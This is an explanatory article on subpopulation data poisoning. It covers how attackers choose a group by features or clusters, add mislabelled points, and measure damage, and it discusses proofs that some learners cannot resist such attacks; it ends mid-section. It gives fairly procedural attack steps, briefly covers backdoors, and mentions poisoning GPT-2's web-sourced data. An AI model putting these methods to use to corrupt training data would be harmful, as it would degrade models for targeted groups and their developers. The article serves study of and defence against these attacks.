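# Subpopulation poisoning attacks: corrupting a model's training data to make it fail on one chosen group of inputs

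## What a subpopulation attack is and how its damage is measured

A subpopulation poisoning attack corrupts a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model fails on one chosen group of inputs but works about as well as it otherwise would on everything else. This group, or subpopulation, is a set of ordinary inputs that share features or lie close together, such as photographs of green cars or the records of older women in a table of personal data. The attacker acts only before training starts and does not alter the inputs the model receives later.

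The name dates from 2019, when Jagielski, Hand and Oprea tried the idea on a single table of personal records in a short workshop paper, *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. In a longer 2020 paper with the same title, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues kept the definition and extended the attack to image and text models.

### Training, testing and poisoning

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Its developers build it from a training set of examples, each of which pairs an input x (the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review, a row of a table) with a label y, the class to which the input belongs. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the loss is small. The loss measures how badly the model's outputs fit the labels. Because the loss adds up over the whole training set, ten similar examples with the same label influence the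 model more than one does.

A model could get a perfect score on its training set by memorizing it, so developers judge it on a test set of examples they held back from training. The model's error rate is the share of test examples it gets wrong, and its accuracy is the share it gets right.

Training does not check whether labels are true, so anyone who can add examples to the training set can influence the model. Data poisoning is the use of this influence to cause harm. The developer believes that training minimises the loss on a clean dataset D, but it actually minimises the loss on D ∪ D_p, where D_p is the attacker's set of poisoned points.

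Adding points can be easy when a dataset has many contributors. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with. An attacker with a few Reddit accounts could have added a page. Spam filters are another example because they learn from users' mail. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) describe spammers who pad their messages with harmless words until the filter can no longer tell good mail from bad.

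### Availability, targeted and backdoor attacks

Poisoning attacks differ mainly in what the attacker wants the model to get wrong. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy on all inputs until the model is useless. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its classification of attacks on machine learning, notes that developers can usually detect this by monitoring standard performance figures, which drop a lot. The attack also requires a lot of poisoned data, usually 10% or 20% of the training data according to Jagielski and colleagues.

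In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer on one known input or a handful of them. Overall accuracy hardly changes, but the attacker has to know the exact inputs in advance, and the attack harms only the model's answers on those inputs. Earlier targeted attacks on neural networks trained from scratch also needed on the order of 50 poisoned points to change a single prediction.

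A subpopulation attack falls between a targeted attack, where the group is a single input, and an availability attack, where the group includes every possible input. The cases of interest are those where the group is small enough for a few poisoned points to suffice but still includes inputs the attacker has never seen. NIST classifies the attack as targeted poisoning instead, but the disagreement is only about categories, and NIST also notes that the attack "generalizes to all samples in a subpopulation". Unlike with ordinary targeted poisoning, the model will also fail on new inputs that fall in the group, even ones that did not exist when the attacker made the poison.

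People easily confuse backdoor attacks with subpopulation attacks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small square of pixels, to some training images and gives those images a false label. The model learns to connect the trigger with that label, but behaves normally until it receives an input containing the trigger. In their lecture notes *Poisoning attacks*, Severi and Oprea (2021) describe the first such attack on modern neural networks, in which the researchers put patterns on images of street signs and poisoned at least 10% of the training set.

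So a backdoor attacker must change both the training data and each input that is to fail. A subpopulation attacker changes only the training data, and the model then fails on natural inputs from people who have done nothing unusual. The disadvantage for the attacker is that the model fails on the poisoned group every time, for anyone, including a tester who happens to check that group, whereas a backdoor has no effect until the attacker uses it.

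### The formal definition

Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of possible inputs that are close to each other under some distance function. They deliberately leave the choice of function open. If the distance is 0 between two people in the same demographic category and 1 otherwise, the subpopulations are demographic groups, which the attacker can find by matching recorded features. Another option is to measure the distance between two images in a neural network's internal representation, which gives clusters of images that the network represents similarly.

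The attacker fixes the group with a filter function F, a rule that returns 1 for every input in the group and 0 for every other input. Write f for the model that training produces from the clean data D, and g for the model that the same training produces from D ∪ D_p. The target damage is then

$$\mathrm{Target}(F, D_p) = \Pr[\,g(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1\,] - \Pr[\,f(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1\,]$$

and the collateral damage is the same expression for inputs outside the group:

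$$\mathrm{Collat}(F, D_p) = \Pr[\,g(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=0\,] - \Pr[\,f(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=0\,]$$

Here (x, y) is a fresh example from 𝒟, the distribution that real inputs come from, and each Pr is an expected error rate, the chance that the model gets the example wrong given which side of the filter it falls on. Jagielski and colleagues write the same difference as an average over single inputs. An input counts as 1 if poisoning turned a right answer into a wrong one, 0 if it made no difference to correctness, and −1 if it corrected a mistake. The average over the group is the rise in its error rate. In one of their experiments, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Poisoning lowered its accuracy on Black women who had finished high school from 91.4% to 76.7%, a target damage of 0.147.

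Subtracting the second term removes the errors that the clean model makes anyway, which matters because models often do worse on some groups without any attacker. Either quantity can therefore be slightly negative. On film reviews with a smaller language model, the average collateral damage was −0.29%, so the poisoned models did slightly better outside the attacked groups than the clean model had.

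A good attack has high target damage and low collateral damage, and uses few poisoned points. These goals conflict, and how strongly depends on F. The 2019 workshop paper by Jagielski and colleagues illustrates this with a linear classifier, which can only separate classes with a straight line. An attack can easily make the classifier misclassify a group at the edge of its class, but it can't single out a group in the middle, because any line that puts that group on the wrong side also puts many of its neighbours there.

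The definition counts any wrong answer as damage. An attacker might want a specific wrong answer, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign rather than a yield sign, and a small change to the formula covers that case. The change is unnecessary with only two classes, because each input then has only one possible wrong answer.

### Why the damage is measured on unseen inputs

Both formulas average over the whole distribution 𝒟, which nobody can observe, so researchers estimate them on a test set. Training examples could give a misleading estimate, because a flexible enough model can learn the wrong label for each poisoned point and still classify every other member of the group correctly. The attack would then look completely successful on the poisoned points, even though no user would ever notice it.

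In earlier work, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked image classifiers so that they misread green cars. Jagielski and colleagues point out that this attack targeted a specific set of pictures and was not tested on held-out green cars. Jagielski and colleagues split each dataset into three non-overlapping parts. The developer trains on the first, the attacker works from the second, and only group members in the third count towards target damage. Rose and colleagues also use test inputs, stopping their main attack when the model misclassifies enough of those in the group.

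The weakness of this method is that small groups have few test inputs, so a handful of predictions can greatly change the measured damage. When Jagielski and colleagues divided their data into 400 clusters, some clusters had no members in the test set.

### What the attacker knows and can do

Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can add points to the training set but can't edit or delete existing ones. This fits someone who publishes poisoned material and waits for developers to collect it along with a large amount of honest data. The attacker does not see the training data or know the model's parameters.

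The attacker's main advantage is auxiliary data, a separate dataset from the same distribution as the training set. The attacker also knows the loss function and has enough computing power to train a comparable model. In the main experiments the attacker knows the architecture too, meaning the type and arrangement of the network's layers, which helps in finding clusters that the victim's model will also group together. In one experiment the attacker doesn't know the architecture, and the attack is weaker but still works. Severi and Oprea call this setting "gray-box", halfway between an attacker who knows everything and one who knows nothing.

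Restricting the attacker to adding points is realistic for any dataset built from public contributions. Assuming that the attacker has auxiliary data is more generous than it first appears. Jagielski and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to the many public datasets, and suggest that a good generative model might work instead, though they did not test this. But in their experiments the attacker has as much data as the victim: 25,000 images each for one image dataset, 7,000 each for a set of faces, and 12,500 reviews each for the text task. A real attacker might have far less data, or data that only roughly resemble the victim's.

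The basic attack also assumes that the attacker can choose labels, because it adds ordinary examples from the group with a wrong label. This is often true when users supply labels along with data, but false when someone else does the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine the labels.

### Counting the poisoned points

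The poisoning rate α is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean training points in the target group. Dividing by the group's size makes sense if the model's predictions for a group depend mostly on the training points in that group. Even at α = 2, with two poisoned points for every clean point in the group, the poisoned points can be a small fraction of the whole training set.

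In Jagielski and colleagues' attack, α is the ratio of added poisoned points to the group's clean training points. If a group has 300 clean points and α = 2, the attacker adds 600 wrongly labelled points. The training set then holds 900 points from the group, two-thirds of them wrongly labelled.

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, a study of whether larger models are easier to poison, use the same symbol for a different operation. Their attacker adds nothing and changes the labels of points that are already there. With n points in the group, the number to relabel is

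$$\frac{\alpha n}{1+\alpha} = \frac{2 \times 300}{3} = 200,$$

which leaves 100 clean points. There are two wrong labels for every right one in both cases, so both count as α = 2.

However, the attacker in Gupta and colleagues' experiments must be able to alter records in the victim's own training set, which Jagielski and colleagues rule out. The two attacks also affect training differently. Adding 600 points triples the group's weight in the loss and leaves all 300 honest labels in place, so wrong labels outnumber right ones by 300. Relabelling keeps the group's weight the same but replaces 200 honest labels with wrong ones, so wrong labels outnumber right ones by only 100. A model that predicts the majority label in each group would make the same predictions after either attack. A model that also uses data from neighbouring groups might not, and the 600 added points would probably affect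 it more. Results at equal α from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Rose and colleagues instead measure how much poison an attack needs. They look for the smallest number of poisoned points that makes the model misclassify at least half of the group, and define the attack difficulty as that number divided by the size of the entire clean training set. They chose half because a few outliers often decided the result in earlier runs that required the model to misclassify every member of the group. They also exclude any group that the clean model already gets at least half wrong, since an attacker would need no poison there.

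Which group seems easier to attack can depend on the measure used. Suppose a training set has 30,000 examples, and a group of 30 and a group of 300 both first fail when the poisoning rate α reaches 2. The two groups are equally hard to attack by poisoning rate, but their attack difficulty differs tenfold solely because of their sizes. The small group requires 60 poisoned points, or 0.2% of the training set, and the large one requires 600, or 2%.

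### One attack in numbers

In the most dramatic case in the workshop paper by Jagielski and colleagues, the task is again to predict income from personal records, using a small neural network trained on 7,841 examples. The attackers chose a cluster with 47 members in the training set and added 78 wrongly labelled points, which is a poisoning rate of about 1.7 for that cluster and about 1% of the whole training set.

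| Test inputs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.5% | at least 79.9% | at most 0.036 |
| Inside the group | 100% | 7.74% | 0.923 (target damage) |
| Outside the group | 83.4% | at least 80.3% | at most 0.031 (collateral damage) |

The paper gives the accuracies inside the group, the overall accuracy before the attack and the limit on collateral damage. The other figures are calculated from these, assuming the group is as common in the test set as in the training set, where it makes up 0.6% of the examples. Some figures are marked "at least" or "at most" because 0.031 is the highest collateral damage reported for the most damaged cluster at any of six attack sizes, so the collateral damage from this attack may be lower. The model's near-total failure on the group accounts for only about 0.6 percentage points of the overall drop, since 0.006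 × 0.923 ≈ 0.0055.

This result, averaged over three runs, was the worst among 31 clusters, and the group probably had only about fifty test inputs. Results for a typical group are much better.

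## Choosing the group and flipping its labels

Jagielski and colleagues divide a subpopulation attack into three steps. The attacker lists candidate groups, each with its own filter function F, selects one, and generates poisoned points for it. All three steps use only the auxiliary data. The steps are modular, so attackers can change how they generate the points without changing how they find groups.

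The attacker can define groups by recorded features (feature matching) or by clusters in a network's internal representation (cluster matching). Both methods work with label flipping, the basic attack, which adds members of the chosen group to the training data with a wrong label.

### Why the choice of group matters

Label flipping can also make the model fail on inputs near the chosen group, so collateral damage stays low only if the model can separate the group from everything else.

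Whether a group is separable depends on the model as well as the data. Gupta and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which each group was a clump of points on a plane. They poisoned one clump at α = 2. Logistic regression's class boundary, which is linear, hardly moved because correctly labelled points in nearby clumps held it in place. A two-layer neural network with 300 nodes bent its boundary to fit the poisoned clump.

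Jagielski and colleagues also tested the effect of selection alone. They took Witches' Brew, an existing targeted attack that computes its poisoned points by optimisation, and changed only the 30 images it tried to make the model misclassify. The images came from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as cars and birds. With 30 random images from one class, the attack succeeded on an average of 7.2% of them over 24 attempts. With 30 images from one cluster within a class, the average was 13.4%. A good part of this gap comes from one cluster, where the attack succeeded on 95.1% of the images. Without the best attempt of each kind, the averages are about 6.2% and 9.8%, so choosing a cluster still helped.

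### Feature matching

In feature matching, the attacker writes down some features and the values they must have. If f is the list of features and V_i is the set of allowed values for feature i, then

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i \in V_i \text{ for every } i \in f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To target Black men, for example, the attacker requires race to be "Black" and sex to be "male".

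The features can be columns of the data itself. In UCI Adult, the table of personal records behind the income task, Jagielski and colleagues used every combination of education level, race and sex. The features can also be annotations added to the data. UTKFace contains about 20,000 photographs of faces, annotated with age, race and gender, and the model in these experiments predicted gender. The groups were combinations of race and one of four age bands (15–30, 30–45, 45–60 and over 60), which gives at most 20 groups with five race categories.

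Only the attacker needs the annotations, and only for the auxiliary data. The UTKFace model takes only pixels as input, yet feature matching still damaged its performance on groups defined by race and age. Jagielski and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns these categories without annotations for them. An attacker who has no annotations can write some by hand or use a substitute. *Spattack* (2025), for example, identifies older users of a recommender system by their interest in medications and canes.

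A few features can produce many groups. Gupta and colleagues take every combination of m yes-or-no annotations, which gives 2^m groups that don't overlap, so three annotations give eight groups and five give 32. Rose and colleagues combine up to three attributes to form 4,338 groups from UCI Adult.

Some of these groups are impractical targets. In their 2019 workshop paper, Jagielski and colleagues kept only groups with between 10 and 100 members in the auxiliary data. Smaller groups were too small to draw conclusions from, and larger ones needed more poison, which made the attack easier to notice. This left 35 groups and probably removed the most common combinations, such as white men who finished high school, so the results apply to fairly rare groups.

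Feature matching suits an attacker who already knows which group to harm, because the attacker can specify that group directly. But the model may not separate the group from other inputs. People with the same race, sex and education can differ in age, job and working hours, so a model may not treat them alike.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that a group is easier to poison when its defining features are explicit in the input. In UCI Adult these features are columns of the table, and in a set of internet comments they are particular words, but in images, features such as age and hair colour are only implicit in the pixels. Target damage was highest on the table and lowest on the images, which fits this idea, but the three datasets also had different tasks and types of model, so explicitness is only one possible reason.

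### Earlier hand-picked groups

Jagielski and colleagues count an earlier attack by Schuster and colleagues as feature matching, although the method had no name at the time. That attack could corrupt every machine translation containing a chosen word.

The attack on green cars comes from Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They picked out three kinds of car in CIFAR-10 by eye: 30 images of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of striped walls. In federated learning, many participants jointly train a model without sharing their data. A malicious participant trained its copy of the model to classify one of these kinds of car as birds.

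The attacker trained on 27 of the 30 green cars, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success on 1,000 randomly rotated and cropped versions of the other three. Jagielski and colleagues are therefore not quite right that this attack had no test on held-out green cars, but results from three photographs show little about how the model handles green cars in general.

The attack was also easier than a typical subpopulation attack because no correctly labelled green cars counteracted the poisoned ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had arranged the data so that only the attacker had training images of green cars. They argue that the attack would still work if honest participants had similar images, but that its effect would fade sooner.

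### Cluster matching

Cluster matching needs no annotations. The attacker lets an algorithm find groups in the auxiliary data, as follows:

1. Train a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model, on the auxiliary data.
2. Run every auxiliary example through the surrogate and record the output of one layer. This list of numbers is the network's internal representation of the example.
3. Shorten the list with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps only the first few. Jagielski and colleagues kept ten when they compared layers on CIFAR-10.
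4. Divide the examples into k clusters with k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle.
5. Pick one cluster as the target. F(x) is 1 if x, after steps 2 and 3, is closer to that cluster's centre than to any other.

Every input has a nearest centre, so the filter function also covers inputs that the attacker has never seen. With tabular data, the attacker can cluster the rows directly, without the network. The 2019 workshop paper did this with UCI Adult, and 31 of the 100 clusters were within its size limits.

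The published algorithm does not specify how to pick the cluster. An attacker might look for one that matches an existing aim, or might want the most vulnerable one. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to disrupt how a self-driving car reads street signs. If the attacker doesn't care which signs the car misreads, clustering can help find the easiest ones to attack.

Finding the most vulnerable cluster in advance is harder than the published results might suggest. Jagielski and colleagues mostly report the one, five or ten groups with the highest target damage on the test set, which they could identify only after running the attacks. A real attacker would have to predict these groups. They could do this by poisoning half of the auxiliary data and testing on the other half, but they would need to train at least one model per candidate. Picking the highest of many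 noisy measurements also tends to overstate the damage. The "worst five" averages are therefore closer to an upper limit than to the damage an attacker should expect from a cluster chosen beforehand.

### Which layer and how many clusters

To find the best layer for clustering, Jagielski and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters using raw pixels, and then using successive layers of a small image network. They report that average target damage over the five worst clusters was 18.7% with raw pixels and 32.7% with the last layer. These figures seem to come from different rows of their results table, one for the five worst clusters and one for the ten worst. The row that starts at 18.7% for raw pixels rises through 25.7%, 27.0% and 28.3% to 29.7% for the last layer. Comparing figures within that row would give a rise of 11 percentage points instead of 14, which is still large.

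A likely reason is that the network chooses a class using its last layer. It treats images that are close together in that layer similarly, so wrong labels on some of them affect its predictions for the others. Images with similar pixels, by contrast, may share only their colours. Each layer produces different clusters, though, so the experiment compares ways of forming groups and doesn't follow one group through the network. It also used only one dataset and one small network. Jagielski and colleagues nevertheless used the last layer in the rest of their experiments.

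If this explanation is right, clusters should work less well when the surrogate and the victim's model represent images differently. Jagielski and colleagues tested this by using clusters from one network, ResNet-50, to attack another, VGG-16. The attack still worked, but at α = 1 the average target damage over the five worst clusters was 15.7%, about a quarter of the 61.6% in their main experiment on VGG-16. Adding more poison hardly helped, with damage of 15.9% at α = 0.5 and 16.1% at α = 2.

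The number of clusters mattered less. Jagielski and colleagues tried 50, 100, 200 and 400, found little difference in the results, and settled on 100. The choice mainly determines the size of the attack. With 25,000 training images, each cluster has 500 images on average if there are 50 clusters, and about 62 if there are 400. At α = 1, the attacker therefore adds poison equal to 2% of the training set with 50 clusters and 0.25% with 400. If there are too few clusters, the attack may noticeably lower overall accuracy, and if there are too many, it affects hardly any inputs.

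### Do the clusters mean anything to a person?

Clusters partly match categories that people would recognise. Among the UTKFace examples that Jagielski and colleagues show, one cluster contains mostly older white men and another mostly older women. A third contains bearded men, men with darker skin, and possibly some white men photographed in dim light. This cluster probably reflects how dark parts of the image are, which few attackers would care about.

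The paper gives only a few example pictures and a description of the clusters. UTKFace's race and age annotations could have been used to measure how well each cluster matches those categories, but the paper doesn't report such a measurement.

### Comparing the two methods

| | Feature matching | Cluster matching |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Auxiliary data with the relevant features recorded | Auxiliary data and, for images and text, a surrogate model, preferably with the victim's architecture |
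| Who is in the group | Everyone with the listed values | Every input nearest to one centre |
| How easy the group is to describe | One sentence is enough | The attacker has to look at examples and may find no clear description |
| Best suited to | Harming a group chosen in advance | Causing a lot of damage when the exact victims matter less |

Cluster matching usually does more damage than feature matching. In the workshop paper's UCI Adult comparison, at α = 1, average target damage over the six worst groups was 42.7% with clusters and 16.9% with features. Collateral damage was also slightly higher with clusters, up to 2.4% compared with 1.4%. This is a little surprising, since the argument for clusters is that the model can separate them from other inputs. Perhaps an attack that changes the model more inside the group also changes it more outside.

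Gupta and colleagues accept that annotated groups are harder to poison but use them anyway, because real attackers are more likely to have a meaningful group in mind. Rose and colleagues make the same argument. An attacker can also combine the methods by clustering the data and choosing a cluster that contains mostly the intended victims, though this misses some of them and affects some other people.

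### Label flipping

Once the attacker has a filter function, making the poisoned points is easy. If the group has n clean training points, the attacker samples αn members of the group from the auxiliary data, gives them a wrong label without changing the inputs, and adds them to the training set.

Label flipping requires no optimisation because the copied examples already belong to the group. Attacks that compute their poisoned points adjust the inputs in small steps to increase the model's loss on the group. They need a model for the calculations and inputs that can change gradually. A pixel's brightness can change gradually, but a person's marital status or a word in a film review can't. Label flipping leaves the inputs unchanged, so the same procedure works for tables, images and text. Its weakness is that it uses whatever points it samples, and Rose and colleagues call it weak relative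 to attacks that can also choose the inputs.

A real attacker would have trouble knowing how many points to add. In the 2019 experiments, Jagielski and colleagues counted the group's members in the victim's training set, which an attacker can't see. The attacker would have to estimate the group's share from the auxiliary data and guess the size of the training set. If the guess is half the true size, α will be half what the attacker intended.

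The attacker can also run out of examples. When the auxiliary data had too few members of a group, the 2019 attack reused the ones it had. If the attacker has as much data as the victim, an attack at α = 2 uses each member about twice. A developer who deletes exact duplicates would remove about half of the poison.

The attacker must also choose which wrong label to use. The 2019 version has two classes and swaps each copied point's label for the other one. The 2020 version gives all the points the same label, which differs from the group's most common one. If there are several wrong labels, it uses the one with the highest loss, which is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

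The two versions differ when a group contains both classes. Suppose a group has 100 clean training points, 80 of them low earners and 20 high earners, and the attacker adds 100 points in the same proportions. Swapping each label adds 80 points marked "high" and 20 marked "low", so the group ends up with 100 of each. If the attacker marks all the new points "high" instead, the group ends up with 120 "high" and 80 "low".

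If a learner gives every member of a group the group's most common label, the first case is a tie and the second would make it switch to "high". If p is the share of the most common class, giving all the poisoned points a single label changes the majority once α is greater than 2p − 1, which is 0.6 here. Swapping each point's label always requires α to be greater than 1.

A mixed group also limits the damage. Before the attack, this learner is wrong about the 20 high earners. Afterwards it is wrong about the 80 low earners instead, so the target damage is 0.6. The damage could reach 1 only if every member of the group had the same true label. Most real models also learn from points outside the group, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

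## The proof that some learners cannot be protected

A learner that gives every member of a group the group's most common training label fails on that group once wrong labels outnumber right ones. Jagielski and colleagues built on this observation to prove that every learner in a certain class is vulnerable to some small subpopulation attack, and that no improvement to the algorithm within that class can prevent this. The proof rests on strong assumptions that real models only partly satisfy.

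### The model

The data come from k groups that don't overlap, and a known function C(x) gives the group of any input x. A random input comes from group i with probability w_i, the group's weight, and nobody knows the weights in advance. Each example in group i has label 1 with probability p_i and label 0 otherwise, and nothing else about the input helps to predict the label. If p_i is 0.8, for instance, 80% of the group has label 1, and the inputs don't show which 80%.

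A classifier here can do no better than assign one label to each group. A learner takes the training data and the function C and returns a list of k labels. It is locally dependent if its label for group i depends only on the training labels from group i. The theorem covers locally dependent learners that minimize training error, and so assign each group its majority label.

This simplifies a model that Feldman (2019) used in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* to explain why accurate models memorize unusual training examples.

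### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, for any training set of n examples from such a distribution, an attacker who adds at most n/k points can make every learner of this kind change its label for some group, with probability above one half. The theorem also has a bound for groups of unequal size. If the smallest group has weight w, fewer than 2wn points are enough with probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/2).

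For example, with 25,000 training examples and 100 groups, the first bound is 250 points, or 1% of the data. The percentage depends only on the number of groups, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

The proof is short:

1. Find the group with the fewest training examples. Since k groups share n examples, this group has at most n/k.
2. Copy all of its examples, flip the label on each copy, and add the copies to the training set.
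3. Suppose that some learner still gives this group its old label with probability above one half.
4. The learner uses only this group's labels and takes the majority, and the attacker has added enough opposite labels to reverse that majority. This contradicts step 3.

The second bound replaces n/k with an estimate of the group's size. The number of training examples from the smallest group is random and averages wn. A Chernoff bound, a standard inequality that limits how often such a count goes far above its average, shows that this number rarely exceeds 2wn. In Jagielski and colleagues' example, where n is 1,000, k is 5 and w is 0.01, the first bound is 200 points and the second is 20.

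### Two errors in the details

The attack in the proof uses one poisoned point too few. Suppose the smallest group has ten examples, all with label 0. After the attacker adds the flipped copies, the group has ten zeros and ten ones, so either label gives ten training errors. A learner that breaks ties in favour of 0 still predicts the right label, and one that breaks them at random does so exactly half the time, but the theorem requires less than half. An eleventh poisoned point gives the wrong label a strict majority, so the learner is certain to switch to it. The extra point also handles a group with no training examples, where there is nothing to copy and a single poisoned point decides the label. The bound should therefore be n/k + 1.

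The attacker also does not need to copy every point if the group's labels are mixed. If *a* points have the majority label and *b* have the other, the attacker needs to add only *a* − *b* + 1 points, all with the minority label. For example, adding 21 points to a group of 100 that is split 60 to 40 changes the split to 60 to 61.

The mixed labels also limit the target damage to 0.2 in this case. Apart from the one extra point, the poisoning rate needed to flip a group in this model always equals the resulting target damage.

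The other error is in the Chernoff bound. For a count X with average μ, its standard form is

$$\Pr[X > (1+t)\mu] \le \exp\left(-\frac{t^2\mu}{2+t}\right).$$

Jagielski and colleagues print the exponent's denominator as 2t instead of 2 + t. At t = 1, the correct exponent is −wn/3 rather than −wn/2. In their example wn is 10, so the correction lowers the guarantee from 99.3% to 96.4%. With the extra point, the attack needs 21 points rather than 20.

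Chernoff bounds are conservative, and calculating the probability directly gives about 99.85%, so the published figure holds in this case. The published formula can still fail for larger groups. If a rare group in a huge dataset has 50 expected examples, the chance that it has more than 100 is about eleven times the formula's limit. That chance is only about 1.6 in ten billion, so the mistake has no practical importance.

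### Two worlds with the same data

The formal proof applies only to learners that choose the majority label, so it leaves open whether a better rule could resist the attack using the same labels. Jagielski and colleagues address this in one sentence of the proof, where they state that no learner can determine whether the original labels or the flipped ones are correct. Comparing two possible worlds makes the argument explicit.

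| | True label | Honest examples | Poisoned points | Group's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 50 with label 0 | 50 with label 1 | 50 zeros, 50 ones |
| World B | 1 | 50 with label 1 | 50 with label 0 | 50 zeros, 50 ones |

The poisoned inputs are ordinary members of the group, so a learner can't tell from them which labels are false. A rule that uses only this data must behave the same way in both worlds, and if it always outputs the same answer, that answer is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem, because a rule that outputs 1 with probability q is wrong with probability q in world A and 1 − q in world B, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more.

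A rule can resist a larger attack only by going against the majority. Suppose the attacker in world A adds 100 ones, so the group has 50 zeros and 100 ones. To resist this attack, the rule has to answer 0. But a group with no attacker could have the same counts, because one third of its members really are zeros and two thirds are ones. The rule would answer 0 there too and be wrong about two thirds of the group, while answering 1 would be wrong about only one third.

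A rule that resists poisoning at rate α on a group with one true label loses (α − 1)/(α + 1) in accuracy on an unpoisoned group with the same mix of labels as the poisoned one. The loss is 0.2 at α = 1.5, 0.33 at α = 2 and 0.6 at α = 4.

The rule also makes smaller attacks easier. If a group has 100 honest examples labeled 1 and an attacker adds 50 labeled 0 (α = 0.5), the majority label is still correct. But a rule designed to withstand α = 2 outputs 0 and misclassifies the whole group.

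If clean groups rarely have such mixed labels, then mixed labels are a useful warning that someone has tampered with the data, but they don't show which labels are genuine.

### Why not ignore small groups?

A learner could be designed so that no prediction depends on only a few labels. Feldman's model shows how this lowers accuracy. In the model, each class is a mixture of many groups, just as pictures of birds include many species, viewpoints and backgrounds. The group sizes have a long tail, meaning a few groups are common and many are rare. The standard example is a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i.

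Many groups then have exactly one example in the training set. If the other groups don't help to predict its label, the learner can only get it right by memorizing it. Feldman measures the memorization of example i in a training set S as

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid S] - \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid S \text{ without } i],$$

where h is the model that training produces. The value is high if the model gives the example its training label only when that example is in the training set.

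Memorizing a lone example helps if about one in every n future inputs will belong to its group, but it hardly helps if the group is much rarer. A learner can't tell from a single example which kind of group it came from, so to be accurate it has to memorize examples from both kinds.

Feldman analyzed a Zipf distribution with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, where about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. A learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error rate is around 15%.

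In the group model, an attacker can easily target these lone examples. Two poisoned points outvote a single clean example, and if a group has no clean examples, one poisoned point decides its label. Deleting suspicious examples is risky. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, points out that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups.

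Feldman allows for some wrong labels. Memorizing a lone label still helps if that label is more likely to be right than any alternative, although the benefit shrinks as the margin narrows. An attacker who poisons one rare group leaves nearly all other lone labels untouched, so developers still have good reason to use a learner that memorizes them. The size of this effect outside the theory is less certain, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, calls it unclear whether such results carry over to more typical datasets.

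### Approximately local learners

Gupta and colleagues tried to extend the theorem to learners that only roughly treat a group as a unit. They call a learner δ-local if, for every training set and every training point x in it,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(f(x),\, f(x')\big) \le \delta,$$

where f is the trained model, which can vary from one training run to the next, and x′ is a random member of x's group. TV is the total variation distance. With two labels, it is just the difference between the probabilities that f(x) and f(x′) equal 1. If δ = 0, the learner is as likely to give label 1 to the training point as to a random member of its group.

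Their theorem covers every group, not only the smallest. For a group of weight w, relabelling 2wn training points causes misclassification with probability 1 − exp(−9wn/5). They prove this only for δ = 0, but argue that the same intuition should hold when δ is small.

The number of relabelled points in the theorem is strange. If wn is 10, the attacker relabels 20 points in a group that usually has about ten. The proof needs only enough changes to reverse the majority, so six are sufficient in a group of ten that all have the same label. In a group of 100 split 60 to 40, the attacker would need to relabel 11 points or add 21.

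For any δ, the definition implies that if the model gives a poisoned training point its false label with probability q, it gives a random member of the group the false label with probability at least q − δ. A learner with a small δ that fits the poisoned points will therefore also fail on the group.

Applying this to real models raises two problems. First, treating a group uniformly is different from depending only on that group's labels. A learner that gives every input the most common label in the whole dataset treats each group perfectly uniformly, yet poisoning a small group would rarely affect it. This conflicts with Gupta and colleagues' statement that δ = 0 gives back the earlier definition of a locally dependent learner. Second, the proof requires a learner that can set each group's label freely, which logistic regression couldn't do in their experiment with clumps of points.

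The other problem is that flexible models can fit contradictory labels. Suppose a network always predicts the training labels of two points from the same group, 0 for an honest point and 1 for a poisoned one. Both predictions must be within δ of the group average, and they differ by 1, so δ is at least 0.5. A network that memorizes every label is therefore far from δ-local on the datasets that attackers create. Extra capacity might let it bend its boundary around the whole group, which is what the attacker wants, or only around each poisoned point, and the definition doesn't determine which will happen.

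### Which learners are local?

Jagielski and colleagues list nearest neighbours, mixture models and overparameterised linear models as locally dependent, citing Feldman. The support for each is different.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example, or the majority label of the closest few. If the groups are well separated, all of those examples come from the input's own group, so the classifier depends only on local labels. The attack still works, but the damage grows gradually with α instead of following the theorem's all-or-nothing pattern. If poisoned and honest points are randomly mixed within a group whose members all have the same true label, a classifier that uses one neighbour misclassifies a share α/(1 + α) of the group, which is half at α = 1 and two thirds at α = 2. With five neighbours, the share at α = 2 rises to 79%.

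The theorem applies most naturally to mixture models, which assign each input to a component of the data and can then give each component its own label.

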